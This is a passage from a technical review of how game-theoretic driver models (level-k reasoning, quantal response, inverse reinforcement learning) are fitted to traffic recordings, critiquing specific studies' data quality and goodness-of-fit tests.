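Quantal response makes estimation possible because it gives every action some probability. Under a strict best response, one driver who once did something suboptimal would be enough to rule the model out. Under the logit rule, the probability that a level-k driver takes action a in situation s is

A driver with preference weights w, rationality λ and reasoning level k takes action a in state s with probability P(a | s; w, λ, k) = exp(λ · Qₖ(s, a; w)) / Σ exp(λ · Qₖ(s, a′; w)), where the sum is over all available actions a′.

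Here w stands for the reward weights, and Qₖ is the total reward that a level-k driver expects after taking the action. It depends on k because the level determines what the driver assumes about everybody else. To score a whole recording, researchers add up the logarithms of these probabilities:

L(w, λ, k) = Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ; w, λ, k), summed over the recorded time steps t.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of w, λ and k that maximize L, which are those that make the recorded actions most probable under the model.

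Suppose a camera records 100 encounters in the merging game from the first section, and the main-road driver yields in 75 of them. Assume that all these drivers are level-1 and that a level-0 driver always goes, so they expect the ramp car to merge. They face the same payoffs as the ramp driver who expected the other to hold, so the probability of yielding is again 1 / (1 + e^(−11λ)). The log-likelihood of the 100 encounters is −69.3 at λ = 0, where the two actions are equally likely, and −65.5 at λ = 0.2. It peaks at −56.2 when λ is about 0.1, where the predicted probability of yielding matches the recorded 75%.

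### From behaviour back to rewards

Reinforcement learning turns a reward into a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The most common variety in driving, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applies the logit idea to whole trajectories, so that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features fᵢ, such as speed or smoothness, the effect of a weight on the log-likelihood of one choice is

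∂ log P(a) / ∂wᵢ = λ · [fᵢ(a) − Σ P(a′) · fᵢ(a′)].

The term in brackets is the amount of the feature in the recorded action minus the average amount the model expects. For example, if real drivers go faster than the model's drivers, the program raises the weight on speed. It stops when the recorded and expected amounts match.

Estimating a driver's reward is harder when two drivers react to each other. A ramp driver's expected reward from merging depends on the main-road driver's response, which depends on that driver's own reward. An inverse game estimates both drivers' rewards together by searching for those under which the recorded trajectories form an equilibrium, or come as close to one as possible. For each candidate set of reward weights, the program has to solve the game and compare the solution with the recordings before adjusting the weights.

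One shortcut is to name one driver the leader in advance and give the other driver the leader's recorded path as if it were known. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, object that this leaves the interaction out, since a recorded path cannot change in response to anything. Their own method keeps the levels unknown and estimates them together with the rewards. It begins with every level equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule at each half-second step:

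P(k | actions up to t) ∝ P(aₜ | sₜ, k) · P(k | actions up to t−1).

In the merging game with λ = 0.1, a level-1 driver on the main road yields 75% of the time and a level-2 driver 45% of the time. If those are the only two candidates, seeing a driver yield once raises the probability of level-1 from 50% to 62.5%, and seeing ten yields raises it above 99%. But if a driver eases off for five seconds and the data are sampled every half second, one decision is counted as ten, so this method probably overstates how certain the driver's level is.

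An older approach leaves reasoning levels aside and estimates how much one driver cares about the other. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle φ that sets the mix of two rewards,

U = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other driver's reward).

At 0° a driver is egoistic, at 45° prosocial (both rewards count equally), and at 90° purely altruistic. At −45° the driver is competitive and wants to do better than the other driver. Schwarting and colleagues learned the rewards from recordings of the US-101 freeway by inverse reinforcement learning. To estimate a driver's angle, they computed the paths that various angles would produce in a Nash equilibrium and gave more probability to angles whose paths were closer to the one the driver actually took.

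Schwarting and colleagues then predicted 92 recorded merges. Compared with a baseline that treated the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, a game between egoistic drivers cut the squared position error by 5%. Using the single best-fitting angle for each merge raised the reduction to 18%, and updating the angle during the merge raised it to 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the angle rather than the game. But the angle is a free parameter, so it can reflect things other than kindness. For example, a driver who drops back because of slow traffic ahead looks prosocial. They also found merging drivers significantly more competitive than the others, but a driver whose lane is ending has to push in regardless of how they feel about other people. A reward that understates this pressure would make the driver look competitive.

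### Fitting λ to left turns

To estimate λ for both drivers at once, researchers usually fit a quantal response equilibrium, in which each driver allows for the other's noise. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted one to drivers turning left across oncoming traffic without a protected signal. They used 132 minutes of drone recordings from the CitySim collection, covering two intersections beside a large garage in Florida, and extracted 819 video frames in which a turning car and an oncoming car were in conflict.

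In each frame the turning driver has three possible accelerations and the oncoming driver has five. The payoff is a weighted sum of three parts:

- *Safety* grows with the time the car has left before the point where the paths cross, and with the gap between the two arrival times.
- *Efficiency* falls with the time the car still needs to reach its exit lane.
- *Traffic rules* contribute a constant, 1 for the oncoming car and 0.5 for the turning car.

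The weights may differ for every combination of the two drivers' actions, and λ may differ with the distance to the crossing point.

Each driver's action probabilities depend on the other's, so Lian and colleagues fit the model with a form of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. They start by assuming that all actions are equally likely. Given these probabilities, a small neural network adjusts the weights and λ to raise the likelihood of the recorded actions. The logit rule then gives new action probabilities, and the two steps repeat. The procedure stopped after 15 rounds, when the probabilities changed by less than 0.01.

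On average, the fitted weights for turning drivers are 0.51 on safety and 0.24 on efficiency, while those for oncoming drivers are 0.36 on safety and 0.40 on efficiency. This difference seems sensible, since the oncoming driver has priority. The λ of oncoming drivers rises as they approach the crossing point, while that of turning drivers peaks 12 metres before it. In the test data, the model predicted the recorded choice 78.8% of the time for turning drivers and 78.5% for oncoming drivers.

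These accuracy figures are probably too high. Lian and colleagues kept the parameters from the training stage with the best *test* accuracy, so they used the test data to choose the model. They also count frames and do not report how many left turns the 819 frames came from. Neighbouring frames of one turn are nearly identical, which makes prediction easier if some are in the training data and others in the test data. The model is also very flexible. It has three weights for each of 15 action combinations and each of two drivers, which makes 90 weights, or 60 free weights because each set of three must sum to one. Smoothing between neighbouring actions reduces this freedom somewhat, but the training data contain fewer than 600 frames.

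Simulations also raise doubts about the value of fitting. Lian and colleagues ran 1,000 random encounters with the fitted model, the same model before fitting, and a Nash equilibrium version. The average encounter took 9.11 seconds with the fitted model, 9.17 with the unfitted one and 10.20 with the Nash version, and there were 19, 15 and 23 collisions respectively. Noisy choice clearly changed how the simulated cars behaved, but the parameters learned from real drivers made hardly any difference.

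### Fitting λ to a whole simulator

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) estimates λ for drivers who make many decisions in a row. It simulates traffic in which cars follow policies that approximate a quantal response equilibrium. Pham and colleagues train these policies by reinforcement learning inside a neural network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. They use two large collections of recordings, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan.

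Here λ affects the likelihood in two ways. It sets how strongly a driver favors higher-value actions, and it changes the value of each action because the other cars also become more or less predictable. So Pham and colleagues retrain the whole simulator for each of seven candidate values between 1 and 20, check how well each version predicts 10,000 held-out human trajectories, and then refine the best value. The seven candidates take 56 hours on a graphics processor, and the refinement takes another 10.

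The estimated λ is 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8 across traffic scenarios. It is about 9.1 for highway merging and about 5.4 for unprotected left turns. The model predicts 6% better with a separate λ for each scenario than with a fixed λ of 10. The estimate varies by less than 5% between training runs with different random seeds.

Pham and colleagues measure how well simulators predict human driving by the average surprise per action in bits, where lower is better. EvoQRE scores 2.83. If drivers chose from a finite list of actions, this would correspond to a typical probability of about 14% for the action the human took. A simulator based on perfectly rational players scores 3.44, or about 9%. A diffusion model that uses no game theory scores 2.87, and its difference from EvoQRE is within the variation between training runs.

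The likelihood is also quite flat around its best value. The simulator scores 2.85 bits at λ = 5, 2.81 at λ = 10 and 2.88 at λ = 15, and repeated runs of the standard version vary by about 0.04. Tripling λ from 5 to 15 therefore barely changes how well the model predicts people, but it cuts the share of simulated scenes in which two cars come within three seconds of colliding from 21.6% to 8.1%.

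λ has meaning only relative to the size of the rewards, and Pham and colleagues do not spell out their reward function, so readers cannot compare their λ of 7.2 with one from another model. The difference in λ between merging and left turns is hard to interpret for the same reason. Drivers may choose more precisely when they merge, or the rewards in a merge may be larger than the model assumes. The paper also still has question marks in place of two citations, so some caution about its numbers seems wise.

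### One recording, several drivers

A driver who brakes hard when a car on the ramp edges over may have reasoned a step further than others, may be unusually afraid of crashes, or may have made a mistake, which the models represent with a low λ. The driver may also have a different idea of what an unthinking driver does. The recording looks the same in every case, so researchers cannot tell from it which of several sets of parameters is right. Economists call this an identification problem.

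In the merging game, if the main-road driver expects the ramp car to merge with probability p, and a crash has payoff −C, yielding is worth p and holding is worth −C · p + 2(1 − p). The advantage of yielding is therefore (C + 3) · p − 2. The five models in the table all exactly reproduce the same recorded behaviour, in which main-road drivers yield in 75 of 100 encounters. All five assume that only the driver's own choice is noisy and that the driver expects others to choose without error. The prosocial driver gives the ramp driver's payoff the same weight as their own.

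| Main-road driver | Expects a merge | Crash payoff | Advantage of yielding | λ that fits | Yields if a merge is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1, level-0 always goes | 100% | −10 | 11 | 0.10 | 75% |
| Level-2, level-0 always gives way | 100% | −10 | 11 | 0.10 | 75% |
| Level-1, level-0 tosses a coin | 50% | −10 | 4.5 | 0.24 | 94% |
| Same, more afraid of crashing | 50% | −20 | 9.5 | 0.12 | 92% |
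| Same as the coin-toss driver, but prosocial | 50% | −10 | 7.1 | 0.16 | 93% |

The level-1 and level-2 drivers at the top are indistinguishable in this game because a change in the level-0 rule cancels the extra step of reasoning. No number of recordings of this encounter would separate them. In the coin-toss rows, doubling how much a driver minds crashing and roughly halving λ gives an equally good fit.

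The last column matters most to an autonomous car. If the ego vehicle starts to merge so visibly that the other driver cannot doubt it, the models at the top predict that a quarter of drivers will hold their speed anyway, while the others predict 6 to 8%. All these models fit the data perfectly, so a planner could use any of them and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of three or four.

The data rule out some models. If level-0 drivers always go, a level-2 driver on the main road expects the ramp car to wait, and so prefers to hold. Such a driver yields at most half the time for any λ, which does not fit the 75%. Recordings of encounters in which the ramp car has clearly committed to going would help separate the models that predict 75% from those that predict more than 90%. Telling 94% from 92% would take several thousand such encounters.

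Tian and colleagues found the same problem with real drivers. They estimated weights for progress, comfort and safety in three ways, using 30 merging encounters from INTERACTION, a public dataset of recorded traffic. When they estimated the levels along with the weights, drivers with the right of way cared mainly about progress and comfort, and merging drivers balanced all three. When they assumed that everybody was level-1, both kinds of driver seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. When they chose a leader and a follower in advance, the weights for drivers with the right of way depended on where the search started, with some runs emphasizing safety and others progress.

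Tian and colleagues had good reason to prefer the model with estimated levels. In 15 further encounters, it correctly predicted 93% of the drivers' decisions to yield or not, compared with 73% and 60% for the alternatives. With two drivers per encounter, that would be about 28, 22 and 18 decisions out of 30. Data can therefore favour one reasoning model over another, at least among those tested. But the estimated reward weights depend on the reasoning model as well as the data, and a researcher who had fitted only the level-1 model would have described the drivers as more cautious.

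Because λ trades off against the size of the rewards, studies usually fix one of them. Lian and colleagues scale their payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and make the weights sum to one, while Tian and colleagues do not learn λ. This removes the trade-off, but λ still absorbs any error in the shape of the reward. When the λ of oncoming drivers rises as they approach the crossing point, they may be concentrating harder, or the payoff may understate how much their choice matters at close range. Pham and colleagues interpret a high λ as a cautious driver, a medium one as an aggressive driver and a low one as a distracted driver. Only the last interpretation fits the definition of λ, because caution and aggression are preferences and belong in the reward.

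### Does a driver keep the same level?

If a driver's k were a stable trait, an autonomous car could estimate it once and rely on it for the rest of the encounter. Laboratory evidence that k is stable is limited. In the two-person guessing games that Crawford and colleagues report, about half the subjects kept to a single rule in many of the games. But these were all versions of the same kind of game, so the result is weak evidence that a person who reasons two steps in a guessing game also does so on an on-ramp.

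The traffic studies mostly suggest that drivers' estimated traits change during an encounter. Tian and colleagues assume that a driver's level stays constant throughout, but noticed in their recordings that drivers sometimes seem to compete for a higher level in the first moments to gain an advantage. In a merge described by Schwarting and colleagues, both drivers look egoistic after two seconds. At five seconds the driver on the main road drops back and looks prosocial, then closes the gap once the other car is in and looks egoistic again. Psychologists suppose social value orientation to be a fairly lasting feature of a person, so an estimate that changes twice within one merge seems closer to a description of what the car has just done.

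It is also possible that the drivers are stable and the models are wrong. If a reward omits something, such as the end of a lane, the estimated level or angle has to change to compensate. Separating the two explanations would require watching the same people in several encounters, but the usual recordings capture each car only once, on a short stretch of road. The I-80 stretch is about 500 metres long, so a car is in view for some 50 seconds at 10 m/s, roughly the average speed that Köprülü and Yıldız found on the ramp and the lane beside it. Most drivers have at most one or two real interactions in that time.

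### What the cameras recorded

Many of these estimates use recordings from the US Department of Transportation's Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) program. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, call the dataset the de facto standard for most of the previous decade's empirical work on traffic flow. The I-80 set, from April 2005, covers 5,648 vehicles, and the US-101 set, from June 2005, covers 6,101 vehicles over 640 metres. Each set spans three 15-minute periods and gives every vehicle's position ten times a second.

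The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) presented the recordings as the most detailed and accurate field data collected. Researchers who looked closely found serious errors:

- In both freeway sets, about 10% of accelerations are beyond ±3 m/s², according to Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*. Taken literally, drivers were stamping on one pedal after the other for no reason. Speeds also cluster around certain values, as if all drivers had the same favourites.
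- *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps between cars, and vehicles that suddenly jump forwards, backwards or sideways.
- *The highD Dataset* (2018) adds collisions that never happened.
- *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) reports errors at almost every shockwave, the moving front where traffic suddenly slows. In one case, a car took on the identity of another after changing lanes. A corrected version of the dataset is public.

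The accelerations are so bad because nobody measured them. The cameras recorded positions, and the accelerations come from comparing positions at neighbouring moments, which magnifies small errors. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ and the frames are dt seconds apart, the resulting acceleration has an error of

√6 · σ / dt².

At ten frames per second, a position error of one centimetre produces an acceleration error of about 2.4 m/s², as much as firm braking, but a speed error of only 0.07 m/s. The acceleration error grows with the frame rate, reaching 22 m/s² at the 30 frames per second of the CitySim recordings unless one calculates acceleration from frames further apart.

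The remedy is to smooth the data by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. Thiemann and colleagues use weights that shrink exponentially with distance in time, with a smoothing width of half a second for positions, one second for speeds and four seconds for accelerations. They acknowledge that the four-second width also smooths real accelerations a little. The effect on short events is large. If a driver brakes at 3.5 m/s² for two seconds, the highest value left after smoothing is about 0.8 m/s². If the same braking lasts one second, the highest value is 0.4 m/s². The smoothed data keep the total change in speed but spread it over many seconds, so hard braking looks like gentle slowing.

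False accelerations in the recorded data and the smoothing used to remove them both affect the fitted rewards. Suppose drivers choose between a gentle and a hard manoeuvre that differ only in a penalty for effort. If 10% of the recorded manoeuvres are hard, the logit rule puts λ times the penalty at log 9, or 2.2. If smoothing cuts that share to 1%, the value rises to log 99, or 4.6. The same drivers then seem to dislike hard manoeuvres about twice as much, or to choose about twice as precisely. False accelerations lower the estimate, making drivers seem either careless about comfort or very erratic.

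Some researchers use reconstructed data instead. Köprülü and Yıldız took the speeds and accelerations for their merging model from a published reconstruction of the first 15 minutes of the I-80 data. This reconstruction has its own drawback for studying merges, because it records only which lane a car is in and omits the sideways movement during a lane change. Ramp drivers use that movement to show other drivers that they are about to merge.

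Newer datasets mostly come from drones. The highD recordings show about 420 metres of German highway, which a car at 100 km/h crosses in 15 seconds. Better video reduces the position errors, but researchers still have to calculate accelerations by comparing frames. Lian and colleagues, for instance, derive theirs from the recorded speeds. To estimate how much of a fitted weight reflects the smoothing filter rather than the drivers' behaviour, researchers could fit the same model to raw, lightly smoothed and heavily smoothed versions of one recording and report how much the weights change.

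## What does a passed goodness-of-fit test show about a driver model?

The level-k highway drivers learned to choose their actions in simulation, so comparing those choices with recorded traffic is a real test of the models. Albaba and Yildiz compared them with about 4,000 recorded drivers and concluded that the models can reproduce up to 77% of driver behaviour on the US-101 freeway. That figure is the pass rate on a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data could plausibly have come from a given model, so its meaning depends on what the test counts as a pass.

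### One driver, one situation at a time

The procedure runs separately for each recorded driver:

1. Sort the driver's recorded moments by state, meaning the combination of lane, distances and trends that the model's driver would see.
2. Drop every state that the driver visited fewer than three times (five times in a second run).
3. In each remaining state, count how often the driver took each of the seven actions, and turn the counts into shares.
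4. Compare these shares with the model's probabilities for that state, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test.
5. Divide the number of states that pass by the number tested. This is the driver's success rate, and the headline figure is its average over all drivers.

Before the comparison, Albaba and Yildiz raise every probability below 1% to 1%, in the model and in the data, and rescale the rest.

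The K-S test puts the possible actions in a fixed order and adds up their probabilities from the start of the list. If H(x) is the model's total up to and including action x, and S(x) is the recorded total, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |H(x) − S(x)|, over all actions x.

Suppose a driver visited a state five times, kept speed three times, accelerated once and slowed down once. The model gives these three actions probabilities of 40%, 20% and 20%, and the other four actions 5% each. The cumulative percentages for the recorded actions are 60%, 80% and 100%, and they stay at 100% for the other four actions. The model's are 40%, 60%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%. The largest gap is 20 percentage points, so D = 0.2.

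The p-value measures how surprising that gap is. It is the probability that five choices drawn from the model itself would give a D at least as large. Here it is 92%, so the gap is not unusual. The standard tables for the K-S test assume a continuous quantity such as height, so Albaba and Yildiz use a version for distributions with jumps, which the statistician W. J. Conover published in 1972. They reject the model for a state if the p-value is below 0.05 and otherwise call the comparison "successful".

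### The pass rates

Albaba and Yildiz tested both versions of their level-k driver, DQN (with coarse categories) and c-DQN (with exact values). They compared both with a uniform benchmark, which gives each of the seven actions a probability of one seventh in every situation. The table shows the average share of states that passed, for 2,168 drivers on US-101 and 1,835 on I-80.

| Model | US-101, 3 visits | US-101, 5 visits | I-80, 3 visits | I-80, 5 visits |
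|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-DQN | 76.7% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| DQN | 40.2% | 34.8% | 46.4% | 41.9% |
| Uniform | 34.0% | 20.5% | 14.9% | 6.3% |

c-DQN is far ahead of the benchmark everywhere. DQN barely beats it on US-101 at three visits, and Albaba and Yildiz acknowledge that this difference is not large.

An earlier version, in the 2019 review by Albaba and Yildiz, used the table-based driver that observes five cars. It compared each recorded state with the level-1, level-2 and level-3 policies, and appears to count a state as modelled if any of the three passed. The benchmark had only one chance to pass each state. Three independent policies that each passed a third of the states would together pass about 70%, so the extra chances could matter a lot, but the real gain is probably smaller because the three levels are similar. The 2020 paper does not specify how it combines its levels.

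In Albaba's thesis, the table-based driver scores 60.9% on US-101 and 36.0% on I-80, at three visits. On US-101 it beats the DQN driver, which sees four more cars. The comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier study left out states that the driver had rarely met in training. Still, the table-based driver's score fell by 25 percentage points from US-101 to I-80, while the DQN driver's rose by six.

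### What three observations can rule out

A model passes when the data fail to contradict it, and three observations can rule out very little. Suppose a model of the merging game predicts that a main-road driver yields 75% of the time, when the driver actually yields 25% of the time. After three encounters, the K-S test rejects the model only if the driver never yielded, which happens 42% of the time. The model therefore passes 58% of the time, even though it has the odds backwards. With five encounters it passes 37% of the time, and with twenty, 0.4%.

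The test is even more lenient towards a model that predicts a 50% chance of yielding. If a driver yields in all five encounters, that model has a p-value of 2/32, or 6.3%, and passes.

Albaba and Yildiz set the minimum number of visits because they know small samples are a problem. In the 2019 review, they note that a single visit can never reject the uniform model, because with seven actions the p-value is at least 2/7. In *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data*, a conference paper from the same year, Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues call the uniform model the "dumb policy" and acknowledge that it still passes in a reasonable share of states because most states have few visits. Having few visits makes it easier for the level-k model to pass too.

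The pass rate therefore falls when there is more data, as the table shows for every model, and when the significance threshold is higher. In Albaba's thesis, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers c-DQN's pass rate on US-101 from 76.7% to 68.2%. In most research a low threshold is the cautious choice, because the researcher hopes to reject the null hypothesis. Here the researcher hopes not to reject it, so a threshold of 0.01 would make every model look better.

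Albaba and Yildiz also misread the p-value. They define it correctly, but then write that a higher value means a higher "probability of the null hypothesis being true", where the null hypothesis is that the driver follows the model. The p-value is calculated assuming the model is true, so it cannot also measure how likely that is. In the example with five visits, the model had a p-value of 92%. A rival model that gives the three recorded actions probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% matches the data exactly and has a p-value of 100%. The two models contradict each other, so they cannot be 92% and 100% likely to be true.

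Elsewhere the paper explains more carefully that non-rejection means there is not enough evidence that the model misrepresents the data, so the model is retained. That is a fair description of the test. The problem is the word "successful" and the paper's conclusion that the pass rates make the models strong candidates for a high-fidelity representation of real drivers.

### What the failures show

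The rejections are easier to interpret than the passes. If a model were exactly right in every state, the test would reject it in at most 5% of them. It rejects c-DQN in 23% of states on US-101 at three visits. Allowing for the 5%, c-DQN must be wrong in at least 19% of the tested states, and the same calculation gives at least 58% for DQN. These are minimum figures because the test misses many errors.

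The comparison with the uniform benchmark is some evidence in c-DQN's favour. The uniform model passes in 34% of states, so in at least 43% of states c-DQN passes and the uniform model fails. In those states there were enough data to reject the uniform model, but the test did not reject c-DQN. At five visits this share rises to 52%.

Both calculations assume that a driver's visits to a state are independent, but the visits probably are not. Albaba and Yildiz do not describe thinning the recorded frames, so they may count one decision several times, as Tian and colleagues probably do when they estimate reasoning levels. Repeated counting can make a correct model fail the test. In the example above, the model gives "keep speed" a probability of 40%. If the driver makes that choice once and holds it for five frames, the test counts it as five choices, and the p-value is under 3%.

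Small samples make the test too lenient, and repeated frames make it too strict. Without knowing how often each happens, we can't tell whether 77% overstates or understates the fit.

### The order of the actions

The K-S test was designed for quantities with a natural order, like heights or waiting times. Driving actions don't have one, because a lane change has no obvious place in a ranking from hard braking to hard acceleration. The order matters because D compares running totals, and these depend on which actions come first.

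Suppose a driver visits a state three times and takes the same action each time, and we test this against the uniform model. Under that model, all 7³ = 343 sequences of three actions are equally likely.

If the repeated action is first in the list, the recorded total jumps to 1 at the first action, where the uniform total is only 1/7, so D is 6/7. Only two of the 343 sequences give a gap that large, the first action three times and the last action three times. The p-value is 2/343, or about 0.6%, and the test rejects the uniform model.

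If the repeated action is fourth in the order, the uniform total is 3/7 before the recorded total rises from 0 to 1 and 4/7 afterward, so D is only 3/7. D is at least this large for 145 of the 343 possible sequences, including all 64 that use only the first four actions and all 64 that use only the last four. The p-value is therefore 42%, and the uniform model passes comfortably.

The driver's behaviour is equally consistent in both cases. The table gives the p-values for every position, including the case of five identical actions.

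| Position of the repeated action | D | p-value, 3 visits | p-value, 5 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last | 6/7 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Second or sixth | 5/7 | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Third or fifth | 4/7 | 15.7% | 3.1% |
| Fourth | 3/7 | 42.3% | 17.5% |

Raising small probabilities to 1% lowers D slightly but does not change any of these p-values. Even if a driver takes the same action five times out of five, the test cannot reject random choice when that action is in the middle of the list.

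Albaba and colleagues list the actions as keep speed, accelerate, slow down, accelerate hard, brake hard, move left and move right. If the test used this order, it would reject the uniform model after three visits in which the driver always kept speed, but not after three in which the driver always slowed down. If they had listed the actions from hard braking to hard acceleration, with the lane changes at the end, "keep speed" would be third and the uniform model would also pass when the driver always kept speed. The pass rates of the level-k models depend on the order too, though it is hard to say in which direction.

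### Levels with decimals

A driver might slow down 40% of the time in a state where the level-0 policy would do so 80% of the time and the level-1 policy 15%, so neither level fits. In *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022) conclude from such mismatches that there are too few levels, and they allow any level between 0 and 3, such as 0.6 or 1.35. The mismatch could also mean that the level-k model is wrong about this driver.

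For each action in a given state, they fit a smooth curve through its probabilities under the four policies for levels 0 to 3. They fit the curves with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a whole function from a few known points. The values of the curves at 1.35 give the policy of a level-1.35 driver. If a curve dips below zero between two levels, they shift all seven values up and rescale them, because a probability cannot be negative.

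For each state of each recorded driver, a program searches for the level whose policy has the highest p-value in the K-S test. It starts from levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 and takes up to 50 steps from each. If the best p-value it finds is above the threshold, the state counts as modelled.

With this method, 80.3% of the states on US-101 passed, compared with 34.8% for DQN and 72.7% for c-DQN. The new model uses the same coarse categories as DQN, so blending the levels more than doubled the pass rate without any new information about the road. Yaldiz and Yildiz write that this is not surprising, since their model contains infinitely many policies and the old one contains only a few.

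That flexibility also makes the test easier to pass. In the merging game, a level-0 driver on the main road always holds and a level-1 driver always yields. The model's probability of yielding changes smoothly from 0% to 100% between those levels, so some level matches any real driver's yielding rate exactly and gives a p-value of 100%. The model cannot fail in this state, so a pass is not evidence that the driver reasons in levels. On the highway, the model has to match the frequencies of seven actions with one adjustable number, so it can fail, and it does in a fifth of the states. But the pass rate is too high, because it comes from comparing the highest of up to 200 p-values with 0.05, and a p-value is valid only for a model chosen before looking at the data.

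The search also runs separately in every state, so the same driver can be assigned level 0.4 in one moment and 1.6 in the next. A fairer test would fit a single level to half of each driver's states and check it on the other half. This would show whether the level describes the driver or only fits a handful of actions.

Most of the levels the search found are below 1.75, most commonly between 1.1 and 1.5. Yaldiz and Yildiz see this as consistent with the beauty contest results. The agreement is weak evidence because the program estimated many of these levels from a handful of actions, and the plot leaves out the states in which no level passed. The level-0 rule is also a sensible way to follow a car in heavy traffic, so a driver who simply follows the car ahead will look like a low-level reasoner, whether or not they are thinking about anyone else.

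Yaldiz and Yildiz also prove a theorem about the best response to a driver at a fractional level, to show that the hierarchy still makes sense. The proof gives a player a payoff of 1 for being exactly one level above the other player and 0 otherwise. The best response to a blend of levels is therefore the level just above the one with the largest weight. Against a blend of 40% level-0 and 60% level-1, that is level-2. In the merging game, this would mean merging in front of a driver who holds 40% of the time, because the payoffs don't depend on how bad a crash is. Waiting is clearly better, as the cognitive hierarchy example showed. The theorem also assumes that each fractional policy is a weighted average of whole-level policies, with no negative weights. The curves do not always meet this assumption, because they sometimes give negative probabilities, which such an average cannot.

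### A low bar

The uniform benchmark describes a driver who changes lanes on two out of every seven decisions and brakes hard on another, even on an empty road. Beating it shows that a model captures the fact that people choose some actions more often than others, but not that it predicts when they choose them or that reasoning about other drivers plays any part in their choices.

Albaba and Yildiz chose their comparison model because a fair one has to give probabilities over the same seven actions, and converting other models to that form takes work. The overall frequency of each action in the recordings would also provide those probabilities, with almost no work. A model based on these frequencies might predict "keep speed 60% of the time, accelerate 15% of the time" in every situation, regardless of the surrounding cars. If it passed in nearly as many states as c-DQN, the level-k reasoning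 would be adding very little. To keep the comparison fair, the frequencies should come from one road and the test data from the other.

Comparing the model with the level-0 rule would also show whether the extra steps of reasoning bring the model closer to real drivers.

The lead over the uniform model is also a poor measure of progress. At three visits, c-DQN leads by 57 percentage points on I-80, compared with 43 on US-101. But c-DQN did worse on I-80, and its lead grew only because the uniform model fell from 34% to 15%. Albaba and Yildiz suggest that drivers on I-80 are harder to model with a uniform distribution. Alternatively, drivers on I-80 may have stayed longer in each state, which would give the test more observations and more power to reject.

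### Which moments get tested

A recorded car crosses the US-101 stretch in about a minute. A state comes up three times in that minute only if the car is in the same lane each time, with the same categories of distance and trend for all nine neighbours. The trend counts as "stable" only if the speed difference is below 0.1 m/s, so most combinations change quickly. The states with three visits are therefore probably those in which the driver stayed for several frames in a row, while little changed around the car.

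Game theory is needed for other moments, such as when a car cuts in or a driver on the ramp forces a gap. Distances and speeds then change several times a second and the state rarely repeats, so the visit threshold is likely to remove many of these moments. Albaba and Yildiz do not report what share of the recorded time remains after the threshold is applied, or how the pass rate differs between steady driving and interactions. A model could pass 77% of the tested states and still predict poorly who yields in a merge.

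Albaba and Yildiz also do not explain how they grouped similar moments into states for c-DQN. If a state consists of exact distances and speeds, a driver practically never visits the same one twice, so they must have done some grouping to count three visits. Nor do they say which distances the network received for each group. Anyone trying to repeat the study would need these details most, because c-DQN accounts for the headline figure.

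Albaba and Yildiz also treat cars in any lane beyond the fifth as if they were in the fifth, because both roads have more than five lanes. A car on an entry lane can then appear to be directly in front of a car that is beside it. Because they calculate accelerations from consecutive speeds, measurement error can also cause a "keep speed" action to be classified as "accelerate".

### How far off the passing states are

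Alongside the pass rates, Albaba and Yildiz report the size of the error, separately for states that passed and states that failed. They define it as the mean absolute error, the average difference between the model's probability and the recorded share over the seven actions:

MAE = (1/7) · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2, when the distributions have no action in common. The mean over seven actions therefore cannot exceed 2/7, or 0.29, but the reported values go up to 1.63. They appear to be sums that were not divided by seven. The thesis's values for the same tests are about one seventh as large, which indirectly confirms this.

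If the figures are read as sums, half of each figure is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong actions. For c-DQN on US-101 at three visits, the sum is 0.71 in the states that passed, so the model misplaced about 36% of the probability on average in states that count as successes. In the states that failed, it misplaced about 76%.

Some of the 36% is sampling noise. Three visits can cover at most three of the seven actions, so even a perfect model would show a gap. But three visits are too few to show how much of the gap is noise, which also makes the test weak. DQN passes far fewer states but has a smaller error in them (25%), probably because c-DQN also passes many borderline states that DQN fails.

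### The second road

Albaba and Yildiz based the distance categories and action sizes on US-101 data. To check whether these choices suited only that road, they repeated the tests on I-80 data, which had no influence on the model. c-DQN's pass rate fell only from 76.7% to 71.5%, which is good evidence that the model is not tuned to the details of one data set.

The I-80 check is weaker evidence that the model would work elsewhere. Both recordings come from the same government program and show congested California freeways. If measurement errors or the grouping of states helped the model on one road, they probably helped it on the other. The check also uses the same K-S test, so it has all of that test's weaknesses.

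In the 2019 review, Albaba and Yildiz describe their validation studies as "still at their initial stages" and plan to collect data from more roads, fit the model's parameters to some of the data and test it on the rest, and add a chi-squared test. The 2020 paper adds a second road but still uses only the K-S test.

### Stronger tests

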